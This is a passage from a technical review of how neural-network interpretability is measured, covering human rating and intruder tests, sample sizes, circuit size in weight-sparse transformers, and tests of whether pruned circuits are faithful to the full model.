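Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper. They had hoped that a neuron with coherent strong activations would usually be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models optimised to have coherent strong activations. SoLU pushes models towards such activations, so a rating of "interpretable" may mean less for a SoLU neuron than for a standard one.

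Strong examples also leave out the cases where a neuron fails to activate. A rater who reads 20 passages about music will conclude that the neuron responds to music, even if it doesn't activate on most passages about music. Showing the rater some of those passages would correct this.

People may also see a common theme where there isn't one. The rating study for *SemanticLens*, an interpretability method for vision models, includes control questions to guard against this. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), participants look at the 20 image patches that most activate a neuron and say whether they see one concept, two, three or more, or no common theme. Half of the control questions mix patches from two different neurons, so a participant who sees one concept in a mixed set is judging too generously.

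Sampling neurons at random matters as much as rating them carefully. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.829 for 430 neurons in vision networks, with language models as judges. The researchers first picked the 20 neurons in each layer whose top images were most alike, and the judges then checked whether one description fitted those same images. The score therefore describes only the best neurons, and their share of the network is unknown. This selection would also bias a comparison across sizes, because a wider layer has more candidates, so its best 20 will tend to score higher even if the typical neuron is no easier to interpret.

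### Questions with a right answer

A rating is an opinion, and raters can differ in how strict they are. Prediction tests avoid this problem by using questions that have right answers.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a two-choice test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine from the opposite end of its activation range. They then saw two new images, one from each end, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine vision models and collected 30 responses per unit from crowd workers who had passed attention checks.

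The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. Participants scored around 80% for all of them, and none was clearly easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest model and one of the oldest. The models were dense and differed in architecture, so the study can't isolate the effect of size or test a constraint meant to make networks interpretable. It does suggest that growth alone did not make vision models much easier to interpret.

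The 80% came from the easiest version of the test, in which the new images were among the most extreme in the dataset. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also drew them from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th. Units that scored well on the easy test didn't necessarily score well on the harder ones, so easy tests don't reliably identify the units people understand best.

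*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used intruder detection for language models. Participants read five short passages with some tokens highlighted. Four of the passages activate the feature being tested, and participants try to find the one that doesn't, which activates other features instead. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. No one has to write a description, so a feature can pass even if it is hard to put into words.

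In each trial, the four active passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The test covers all ten tenths to check whether understanding extends to weak activations. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the activations were strong. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance.

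In a variant, all five passages activate the feature, and the intruder differs only in how strongly it does so. If a feature were either on or off and had one meaning, the intruder could only be found by guessing. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when the intruder had the weakest activation and the other four passages had the strongest. Many features must therefore represent the degree of something or respond to different things at different strengths.

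Tests that check only whether a unit is active can miss errors in a description of how strongly it activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) swapped the parts of each description that covered strong and moderate activations for 80 synthetic features. On-off scoring ranked the correct description above the swapped one for at most 22 of the 80, because both versions predict activity in the same places.

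### Do language-model judges agree with people?

Paulo and Belrose also gave the intruder test to several language models and scored the features with two of the description-based methods, fuzzing and detection. The table shows the correlation between each set of scores and human accuracy on the intruder test, where 1 is perfect.

| Score | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
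| Intruder test, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |

On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87, so the best language models come close to human agreement when they do the same task. Detection scores agree with human scores much less. Korznikov and colleagues rely on a description-based score for the Sparse Transformer and say that such scores align closely with human assessments. That looks too optimistic if detection is typical of these scores. However, the human scores are noisy because they rest on only 10 to 20 questions per feature, which lowers every correlation in the table.

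A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are equal. The human raters gave most features higher interpretability scores than Claude did. If the gap were the same for all features, it would have little effect on a comparison across model sizes. But if the gap were wider for complex concepts, and larger models had more of these concepts, Claude's scores would fall with size even if people understood the units just as well. The 56 features came from one small model, so they can't show which is the case.

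People also agree less with automated scores when the scores are close. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked crowd workers 1,000 questions that compared the top images of two neurons. When the neurons' automated scores differed by less than 0.1, people agreed with the ranking 55.7% of the time, barely better than chance. When the scores differed by between 0.8 and 0.9, they agreed 93.5% of the time.

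### How many units a comparison needs

Suppose that 60% of the units in one model are interpretable and 50% in another. A study that rates a random sample from each should detect the difference most of the time. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference that exists, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of units required from each model is

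$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The next table turns the question around and gives the smallest difference that a study of each size can reliably detect, for shares on either side of 50%.

| Units rated per model | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
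|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points |
| 30 | 34 points |
| 60 | 25 points |
| 100 | 19 points |
| 385 | 10 points |
| 1,560 | 5 points |

Elhage and colleagues used 60 neurons per model, just enough to detect their 25-point lead at a single model size. With the same sample, they would have detected a 10-point lead only about one time in five. A study that inspects a few dozen units would probably miss a drop of 10 or even 20 points between a small model and a large one, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

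Testing whether a lead shrinks takes even more units, because the uncertainties of four models add up. A study would need roughly 770 units from each model to detect a fall in the lead from 25 to 15 points.

At one or two minutes per neuron, rating 385 neurons from each of two models takes 13 to 26 hours. A bigger problem is that raters may apply different standards, which rating more neurons cannot fix. Elhage and colleagues mixed each SoLU model's neurons with those of its baseline, which keeps the comparison fair between models of the same size. To measure a trend across sizes, every rater should also see neurons from all the sizes, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from.

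Prediction tests need fewer units because each unit gets a graded score instead of a yes or no. In Zimmermann and colleagues' pilot study, unit scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. They calculated that they needed 86 units per model to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy, under stricter settings than those above, and used 84 for practical reasons. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, about 36 would be enough. Each unit needs many responses, though, and the researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. The sample sizes for the two kinds of test aren't interchangeable, because ten points of accuracy on a two-choice test is a different quantity from ten points in the share of interpretable units.

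### Human evidence on recent constrained models

Few human evaluations of constrained language models appeared in 2025 and 2026, and none seems to have repeated the SoLU comparison, in which raters judged units from models of several sizes without knowing which model each unit came from. Researchers have read circuits in weight-sparse transformers by hand, but this differs from rating a random sample of units.

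Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 neurons in the Sparse Transformer and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. If the 20 were a random sample, it is unlikely that a large share of the model's neurons are unreadable. But even if only 86% of the neurons were readable, all 20 in a random sample would be readable about 5% of the time. The share of readable neurons could therefore fall moderately from one model size to another even if every sampled neuron was readable at both sizes.

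Madsen and colleagues ran a larger, blinded study for Steerling-8B, but it examined whether the names of the model's concepts made sense to people. Language models had built and named the concept library. Nine annotators saw lists of words unusually common in texts tagged with a concept, for 100 concepts in all. They wrote a name for each list and rated how coherent it was. In 55% of the responses, the annotator judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they were incoherent or noisy.

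Eight annotators then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the language model's names averaged 3.98 and the human names 3.50. Names taken from related but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them. This is good evidence that the library's names are meaningful. However, the word lists came from tagged text rather than from Steerling-8B's activations, so the results would have been the same for a model of any size. Madsen and colleagues also cite the study to support using a language model to judge whether the tokens that a concept promotes inside Steerling-8B match its name, but the annotators never rated those tokens.

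## Circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

Circuit size is the number of connections a model needs for one behaviour. Explanation scores and human ratings examine units one at a time, so they can miss that a model with clear neurons could still be hard to understand if each behaviour depended on thousands of them. Gao and colleagues, who released their weight-sparse transformers in November 2025 and published the paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used circuit size as their main measure of interpretability. Their results are the main evidence for claim (c), that constrained models can reach better interpretability at a given loss as they grow.

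### Training with almost no connections

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. Their training text is Python code that GPT-4 models wrote. About 10 billion tokens of it are deliberately simple and repetitive, in the hope that interesting circuits would appear in small models, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python.

At each training step AdamW, a standard optimizer, first adjusts every weight as it would in a dense model. The training program then zeroes all but the largest weights, ignoring their signs. Suppose a neuron has four weights and may keep two:

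- after the update: (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7)
- after the cut: (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7)

The optimizer still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight larger than one of those kept. Training can therefore change which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

Gao and colleagues begin with a dense model and steadily lower L0, the number of nonzero weights, over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. They found that this gradual reduction helps training a lot, presumably because the optimizer can explore many connections before narrowing them to a few.

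The rule also covers the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, so models in the size comparison can be made wider without adding nonzero weights. A milder rule for activations keeps only the quarter with the largest absolute values at each node.

The models keep one dense component, a table that raises or lowers the score of each possible next token given only the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The smallest L0 in the study is 0.9 million, so the reported L0 can't include the table. The table is easy to read, but comparisons with other models by parameter count need to account for it.

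### Measuring a circuit

Gao and colleagues define nodes very finely. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. They measure circuit size in five steps:

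1. **Choose a behaviour.** Each of the 20 tasks offers two possible completions. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the detail that decides the answer, so a general preference for one completion doesn't help.
2. **Learn which nodes to keep.** Every node $i$ gets a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and it stays in the circuit if the number is positive. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's own weights stay the same.
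3. **Freeze the others.** Each node outside the circuit takes its average activation over the training text (mean ablation). It can then carry no information about the current prompt, but later layers still receive a typical value from it.
4. **Fix the accuracy.** The number of nodes goes up or down until the loss on the task is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct completion a probability of about 86%, since $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$. Without a shared target, a model could appear to have small circuits just because its circuits performed badly.
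5. **Count the edges.** The final measure is the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks.

The second step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes in the circuit and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Keeping or dropping a node is an abrupt change, which gives an optimizer no gradient to follow, so Gao and colleagues use the gradient of a smooth curve in its place.

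The geometric mean prevents one large circuit from dominating the result. For three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the ordinary average is 370 and the geometric mean is 100. The geometric mean falls by the same proportion whichever of the three circuits is halved.

This procedure gives the smallest circuit the search found, but a smaller one may exist. Gao and colleagues tune the search over 256 pruning runs for every combination of model and task, and report that results improve dramatically towards the end. A larger model has more nodes to search through, so its circuits are more likely to come out too large. This bias can't explain a finding that circuits shrink as models grow. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises a more basic objection, presenting evidence that pruning can find circuits the original model doesn't really use. Gao and colleagues concede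 that mean ablation is an imperfect test but think it unlikely to overstate interpretability.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared circuits in a sparse model and a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges, and the ratio was roughly the same at every target loss they tried.

Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted. Pruning removes nodes but not individual edges, so a circuit includes every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. For example, if 10 neurons in a dense model each read from the same 10 residual channels, the circuit has 100 edges, even though 80 of them may hardly matter. If each neuron in a sparse model reads from only two of the channels, the circuit has 20 edges, making it five times smaller with the same number of nodes.

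The dense model's weak edges can still matter, because many small effects can add up, and a complete explanation would have to account for them. But the factor of 16 doesn't mean the dense model uses 16 times as many important connections. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be ideal. Doing so in both models would give a fairer comparison.

They also ran the test in reverse, ablating only the nodes in the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The first test shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and the second shows that the rest of the model can't replace it. If the model had an equally good mechanism elsewhere, the circuit would pass the first test but fail the second.

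### How the model closes a string

The clearest circuit in the study predicts whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full.

The circuit relies on an attention head, the part of an attention layer that decides which earlier tokens to copy information from. The head computes a key and a value at each earlier token and a query at the current one. For a head with a single channel, and leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention to token $j$ and the head's output are

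$$a_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $q$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $v_j$ the value. Tokens whose keys match the query get most of the attention, and the head copies their values.

The model closes a string in four steps:

1. The token that opens the string activates one residual channel if it has a single quotation mark and another if it has a double one.
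2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn these into two new signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
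4. A positive output makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative output a single one.

The tokens in between don't interfere because the opening mark gets almost all of the attention. In an example with invented numbers, the query is 2, and the key is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^8 / (e^8 + 9)$ of the attention, or about 99.7%. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is almost exactly 1 or −1.

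Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant outside the task. Fixing it at one value across all of the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore preserves about 82% of the query's contribution. Treating the query as constant is a good approximation, but the query probably has another minor function outside the task.

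Some of the circuit's nodes keep their meaning on ordinary code. The channel that the attention head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero outside strings. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it was clean, and they say that not all nodes are so monosemantic.

### Counting brackets, and getting it wrong

A second circuit takes an average to determine whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested inside another list.

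The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds these up into a value that is high at each opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero, so it attends to every token equally and outputs the average of this value over the context. A high average indicates a nested list. A second head, in layer 4, applies a threshold to the average, and the model predicts two brackets if the average is above it.

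An average is a crude way to count, and the circuit suggests two ways to fool the model. In these invented examples, the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |
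| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |

Both attacks worked. A stray bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Very long nested lists made it predict only one closing bracket, in both the full model and the pruned circuit. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar capability, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. This doesn't prove the dense models count the same way, because other counting methods could also fail on long lists.

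These predictions are stronger evidence than circuit size that the researchers understood the circuit. The circuit might have been just as small if they had misread it, but they probably would not have predicted two unusual errors.

The bracket circuit needed more simplifying than the string circuit. Layer 3, for example, seems to amplify the count from layer 2. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's, which did less than a fifth as much damage as removing it. They then left layer 3 out of the description and scaled up the layer 2 signal. They warn that rescaling too freely can hide superposition.

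### Connections outside the circuit

Researchers who already know what a circuit does can ignore the rest of the network, but someone who wanted to understand the whole model would have to find the circuit by following connections from node to node. Gao and colleagues therefore counted all the connections of each circuit's parts. The circuit in their third example determines whether a variable is a string or a set (a Python collection). One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines the variable, and a later head uses the name to look up the type.

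| Behaviour | Parts counted | All their connections | Connections per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | 14 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | 47 |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 connections. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find it without knowing the task, but less hopeful about the other two circuits. The figure of 283 connections for bracket counting excludes another 1,217, which belong to 59 attention channels and neurons that the simplified circuit omits.

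These are favourable cases. The researchers picked three of the 20 tasks because they looked simple, then spent about a day on each. The string and bracket circuits also come from different models, so the harder task may not be the only reason the bracket circuit has more connections. Still, counting brackets is a trivial skill for a language model, and the parts of its circuit already have 1,500 connections.

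### What changed as the models grew

The size comparison covers models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero parameters and roughly ten million to a billion total parameters. Their average circuit size ranges from about 500 to about 4,000 edges. The 9-edge string circuit is unusually small, partly because the task is easy and partly because the researchers removed leftover nodes by hand.

Gao and colleagues offer two reasons why widening the models at a fixed L0 reduced both the loss and the circuit size. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, so training can find better ones, and each neuron has fewer connections. With 3.7 million nonzero parameters, going from 29.7 million to 475.1 million total parameters lowers the nonzero share from 1 in 8 to 1 in 128. The model becomes about four times as wide, so each neuron has about a quarter as many connections.

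The second reason makes the result less surprising. If every node has fewer connections, a circuit with the same number of nodes will tend to have fewer edges even if the computation is no simpler. The improvement isn't just an artefact, because the circuits still had to reach the same task loss, but comparing node counts would help show how much of the improvement comes from simpler computation.

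The activations offer some independent support. Gao and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the residual stream, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are very large. Kurtosis rose when they made the models wider or lowered L0. This suggests that information was concentrated in fewer channels, which should make the channels easier to read. However, kurtosis does not measure whether a person could understand them.

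Lowering L0 at a fixed total size made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger, at least for the amounts Gao and colleagues tried. They also found that increasing width made circuits smaller. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so circuits could become either smaller or larger as models get wider and are trained for longer.

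They also caution that they ran many experiments with slightly different settings, which makes numbers from different plots hard to compare. The direction of each trend is probably more reliable than any exact figure.

### When small circuits have complicated nodes

A circuit with few edges can still be hard to explain if its nodes carry detailed information in the strength of their activations. Gao and colleagues tested for this by forcing every node in a circuit to be either on or off. They gave each node two allowed values, $\ell$ and $r$, and replaced its activation $x$ with

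$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } x < (\ell + r)/2 \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The change was gradual so that the values could adjust. If a circuit still works afterwards, an explanation only has to cover when each node is on; otherwise it also has to cover how strongly each node activates.

All the circuits started with a task loss of 0.15. Afterwards, the average loss across tasks was about 0.25 to 0.5, depending on the model. The probability of the correct completion fell from about 86% to between 61% and 78%. Many circuits still performed well, but on average the strength of the activations clearly mattered.

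Wider models with the same L0 tended to do better on this test, which agrees with the result for circuit size, although the measurements were very noisy. For L0 itself, the two measures disagree:

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size | On-off test |
|---|---|---|---|
| More total parameters, same L0 | Better | Better | Better, but noisy |
| Lower L0, same total parameters | Worse | Better | Worse |

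The sparsest model ranks as the most interpretable by circuit size alone, but a less sparse one ranks higher on the on-off test.

A possible explanation is that a tight limit on connections favors encoding several meanings in the strength of one activation. In the bracket circuit, for example, one channel has three distinct levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Two on-off channels could carry the same information, but they would need more connections.

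A person can still understand some nodes that fail the on-off test. Gao and colleagues understood the three-level channel well, and they found others whose values rise steadily through the text, so that a head attends more to recent tokens. The test is therefore too strict a measure of readability, but it detects complexity that an edge count misses. A study that pushed sparsity further in larger models would need to report both measures.

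### The limit at tens of millions, and the cost

Gao and colleagues' size comparison stops at 14.8 million nonzero parameters, so it doesn't measure how readability declines beyond the tens of millions, where they report difficulty. They also say that in more complex tasks, concepts often remain spread across several nodes that have other functions too. Making the models much wider might help, since SAEs often have millions of features while these models have thousands of channels. But some overlap may be useful enough that models will always keep it.

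The compute requirement is the more immediate obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Modern AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, those units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Because a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered, the fast units waste nearly all of their work on zeros, and using the slower units instead gives up most of the chip's speed.

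Even when most weights are zero, the optimizer has to compute an update for every weight, because any of the zeroed ones might become nonzero again. It also stores running averages for all of them, and discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse. Starting from a dense model further increases the resources needed for training.

Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that scattered weights will never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised hardware. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. When they announced the work, they said they aimed to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. They hope its circuits would also appear in larger dense models.

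### Bridges to dense models

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

Besides the usual prediction loss, training penalises inaccurate translation and, when a bridge joins the two models, output that differs from the dense model's own prediction. For example, the dense model might run its first two layers, a bridge would translate the result, and the sparse model would finish the computation. Training includes switches in both directions, but only one at a time.

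The researchers tested the result by changing one node in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. Both models had four layers. In the first test, the node represented the type of quotation mark. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark, and they pushed the node towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, the node was active on Python lines that begin with words such as "if" and "while" and end in a colon. Changing it made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker.

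Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose both nodes by hand. A successful change shows only that the translated direction affects the right output, and the dense model could still compute the quotation mark's type differently. They also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models that differ only in their random starting point. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict, so this is weak evidence that the models use the same circuits.

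If bridges worked on larger models, researchers could limit the compute needed by training the sparse model only on text related to one concern, such as deception. They would then explain only a small part of the dense model's behaviour.

### Later attempts

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained larger weight-sparse models with the same basic method. Their main models have 8 layers and about 416 million total parameters, and 25% to 90% of the weights are zero, depending on the model. If those percentages apply to the whole model, even the sparsest has about 42 million nonzero parameters, nearly three times the largest L0 in Gao and colleagues' size comparison.

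This doesn't show that the limit has moved. In their sparsest models, one weight in ten is nonzero, compared with about one in a thousand in Gao and colleagues' sparsest. The models also learned only one narrow skill, predicting the next step of short artificial proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The main models are all the same size, so comparing them can't show how results change with size.

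When Sheng and Fu trained on proofs in more varied formats, accuracy fell, even though the rules of proof stayed the same. The drop was especially large in the model with 75% of its weights at zero, which they used for much of their circuit analysis. This bears on growth because large models train on varied text. If sparse models have particular trouble with such text, experiments on uniform data will overstate how capable they would be on it.

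Sheng and Fu also compared circuits from a dense model and the model with 75% zeros. They grouped connections by layer and type, took the ten highest-scoring groups from each model, and divided the number of shared groups by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selection weighted by the same scores. A sparse model's circuits may therefore be a poor guide to those of a dense model trained separately on the same task, which makes it more important to couple the two models with bridges.

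Other groups avoid training from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts with a trained model and makes its attention sparse while preserving the original loss, so fewer components are involved in particular behaviours. *Sparse Weight Decomposition* rewrites a dense weight matrix as two sparse ones, with units in between that researchers can switch off. Its experiments cover every layer of GPT-2 Small, but only one matrix from each of three larger models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). These methods need less compute than sparse training and can reach larger models, but they lose the main attraction of Gao and colleagues' approach, which is that the whole model has few connections from the start.

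## Whether the extracted circuits are faithful

Circuit size is a useful measure of interpretability only if the model uses the circuit. The part of a network left after pruning may do the task differently from the full model. Claim (c), that growth improves the capability-interpretability frontier, therefore depends on whether the circuits in weight-sparse models are faithful, and equally faithful at every model size.

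### Sufficiency, necessity and new inputs

Many tests of faithfulness use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let $Q$ be the average margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use this margin to measure two properties. A circuit is sufficient if it keeps the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour:

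$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{Q(\text{circuit alone})}{Q(\text{full model})} \qquad \text{necessity} = Q(\text{full model}) - Q(\text{model without circuit})$$

If the full model has a margin of 4, the circuit alone has 3.6 and the rest of the model has 0.5, then sufficiency is 0.9 and necessity is 3.5.

Removing many components from a model does some damage whichever ones they are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare removing a circuit with removing a random set that has the same number and types of components. Their necessity score is the accuracy without the random set minus the accuracy without the circuit, divided by the full model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90% for the full model, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the score is (0.80 − 0.35) / 0.90 = 0.5.

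A circuit can pass both tests on the prompts used to find it and still behave differently from the model elsewhere. A third test is agreement on new inputs. One simple measure is the share of $n$ new prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{circuit}(x_i) = \text{model}(x_i)\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. A faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. The bracket-counting circuit did well on this criterion, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict that the full model would fail on long nested lists. This is good evidence that one circuit is faithful, but the averages behind claim (c) cover 20 tasks.

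### How deleted nodes can cancel out

Suppose a circuit contributes +2 to the margin, and two nodes outside it, A and B, contribute +3 and −3.

| Deleted | Margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A only | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| B only | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Deleting node A alone makes the model give the wrong answer, so A matters. But deleting both nodes together changes nothing, which makes the circuit look fully sufficient without them.

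*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition for such cases, requiring every subset of the model's parts that includes the important ones to reproduce the model's output. By this standard A and B are both important, and an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete.

The effects of randomly deleted nodes would rarely cancel this neatly. But pruning searches for deletions that give a low loss with few remaining nodes, so it will tend to find useful cancellations where they exist.

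### Drori's replication

Jacob Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) repeats the comparison of sparse and dense models, then examines the circuits more closely. Drori trained four two-layer transformers on children's stories. The dense one had 128 residual channels and 1.4 million parameters. The three sparse ones had 1,024 to 4,096 residual channels and 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero parameters.

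There were three tasks:

- **Pronoun matching:** continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or the same kind of sentence about a girl with "she".
- **Indirect objects:** continue "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her", which refers to the first person named.
- **Question marks:** decide whether a short sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

The main result mostly held up. At a given task loss, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. For that task, Drori kept only sentences that the dense model predicted well, which may have favoured the dense model.

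Drori counted nodes, which gives better evidence of simpler circuits than the edge counts behind the original 16-fold difference. But the models had different numbers of nonzero parameters, so the size of the difference means little.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori next changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was nonsensical, with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability above 95% for the nonsense word. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

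The nonsense circuit is three times larger, so circuit size is some evidence of what the model has learned. But a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the model performs the task in that way, or at all. Every study of this kind could include a nonsense task as a baseline. If real tasks needed about as many nodes as nonsense ones, we would learn little about the model from their circuits.

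The baseline may also change with model size. A model four times as wide has about four times as many nodes, so the number of possible 30-node circuits grows by a factor of about $4^{30}$, or $10^{18}$, and some of the added circuits may do the task by accident. Pruning could therefore find smaller circuits in wider models even if the models' own computation were no simpler. But good circuits are also harder to find among so many, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

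### Nodes that change their role

One pronoun circuit contains nodes from a single attention head. In the full model, the last token attends strongly to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends to every token equally there. The head still picks up the name's gender because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A reader of the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model averages over the sentence instead of looking up the name.

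Drori also found nodes whose activations mean something different after pruning:

| Node in the circuit for | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, layer 0 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Indirect objects, layer 1 | Shows the gender of the first name | Doesn't depend on the first name at the last token |
| Question marks, layer 1 | Separates questions from other sentences | Doesn't separate them |

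Pruning can change these nodes' activations by deleting other nodes they take input from. A description of a node that is correct for the pruned model may therefore be wrong for the full one. Comparing each node's activations in the two models would be an easy check. Gao and colleagues examined some nodes on ordinary code and found that the quotation-mark channel kept its meaning.

Pruning a model to make it smaller can also change what its components do. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights. All 26 attention heads in a well-studied circuit for identifying indirect objects remained, but some that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one, and accuracy on the task fell to 17.7%. Checking only that the expected components were still present would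 have missed the problem.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

For the indirect-object task, Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. Two rules give the right pronoun on such prompts, but only one of them works when the genders are the same:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Reverse the second name | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
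| when leo went to the shop, jose urged | him | her | him |

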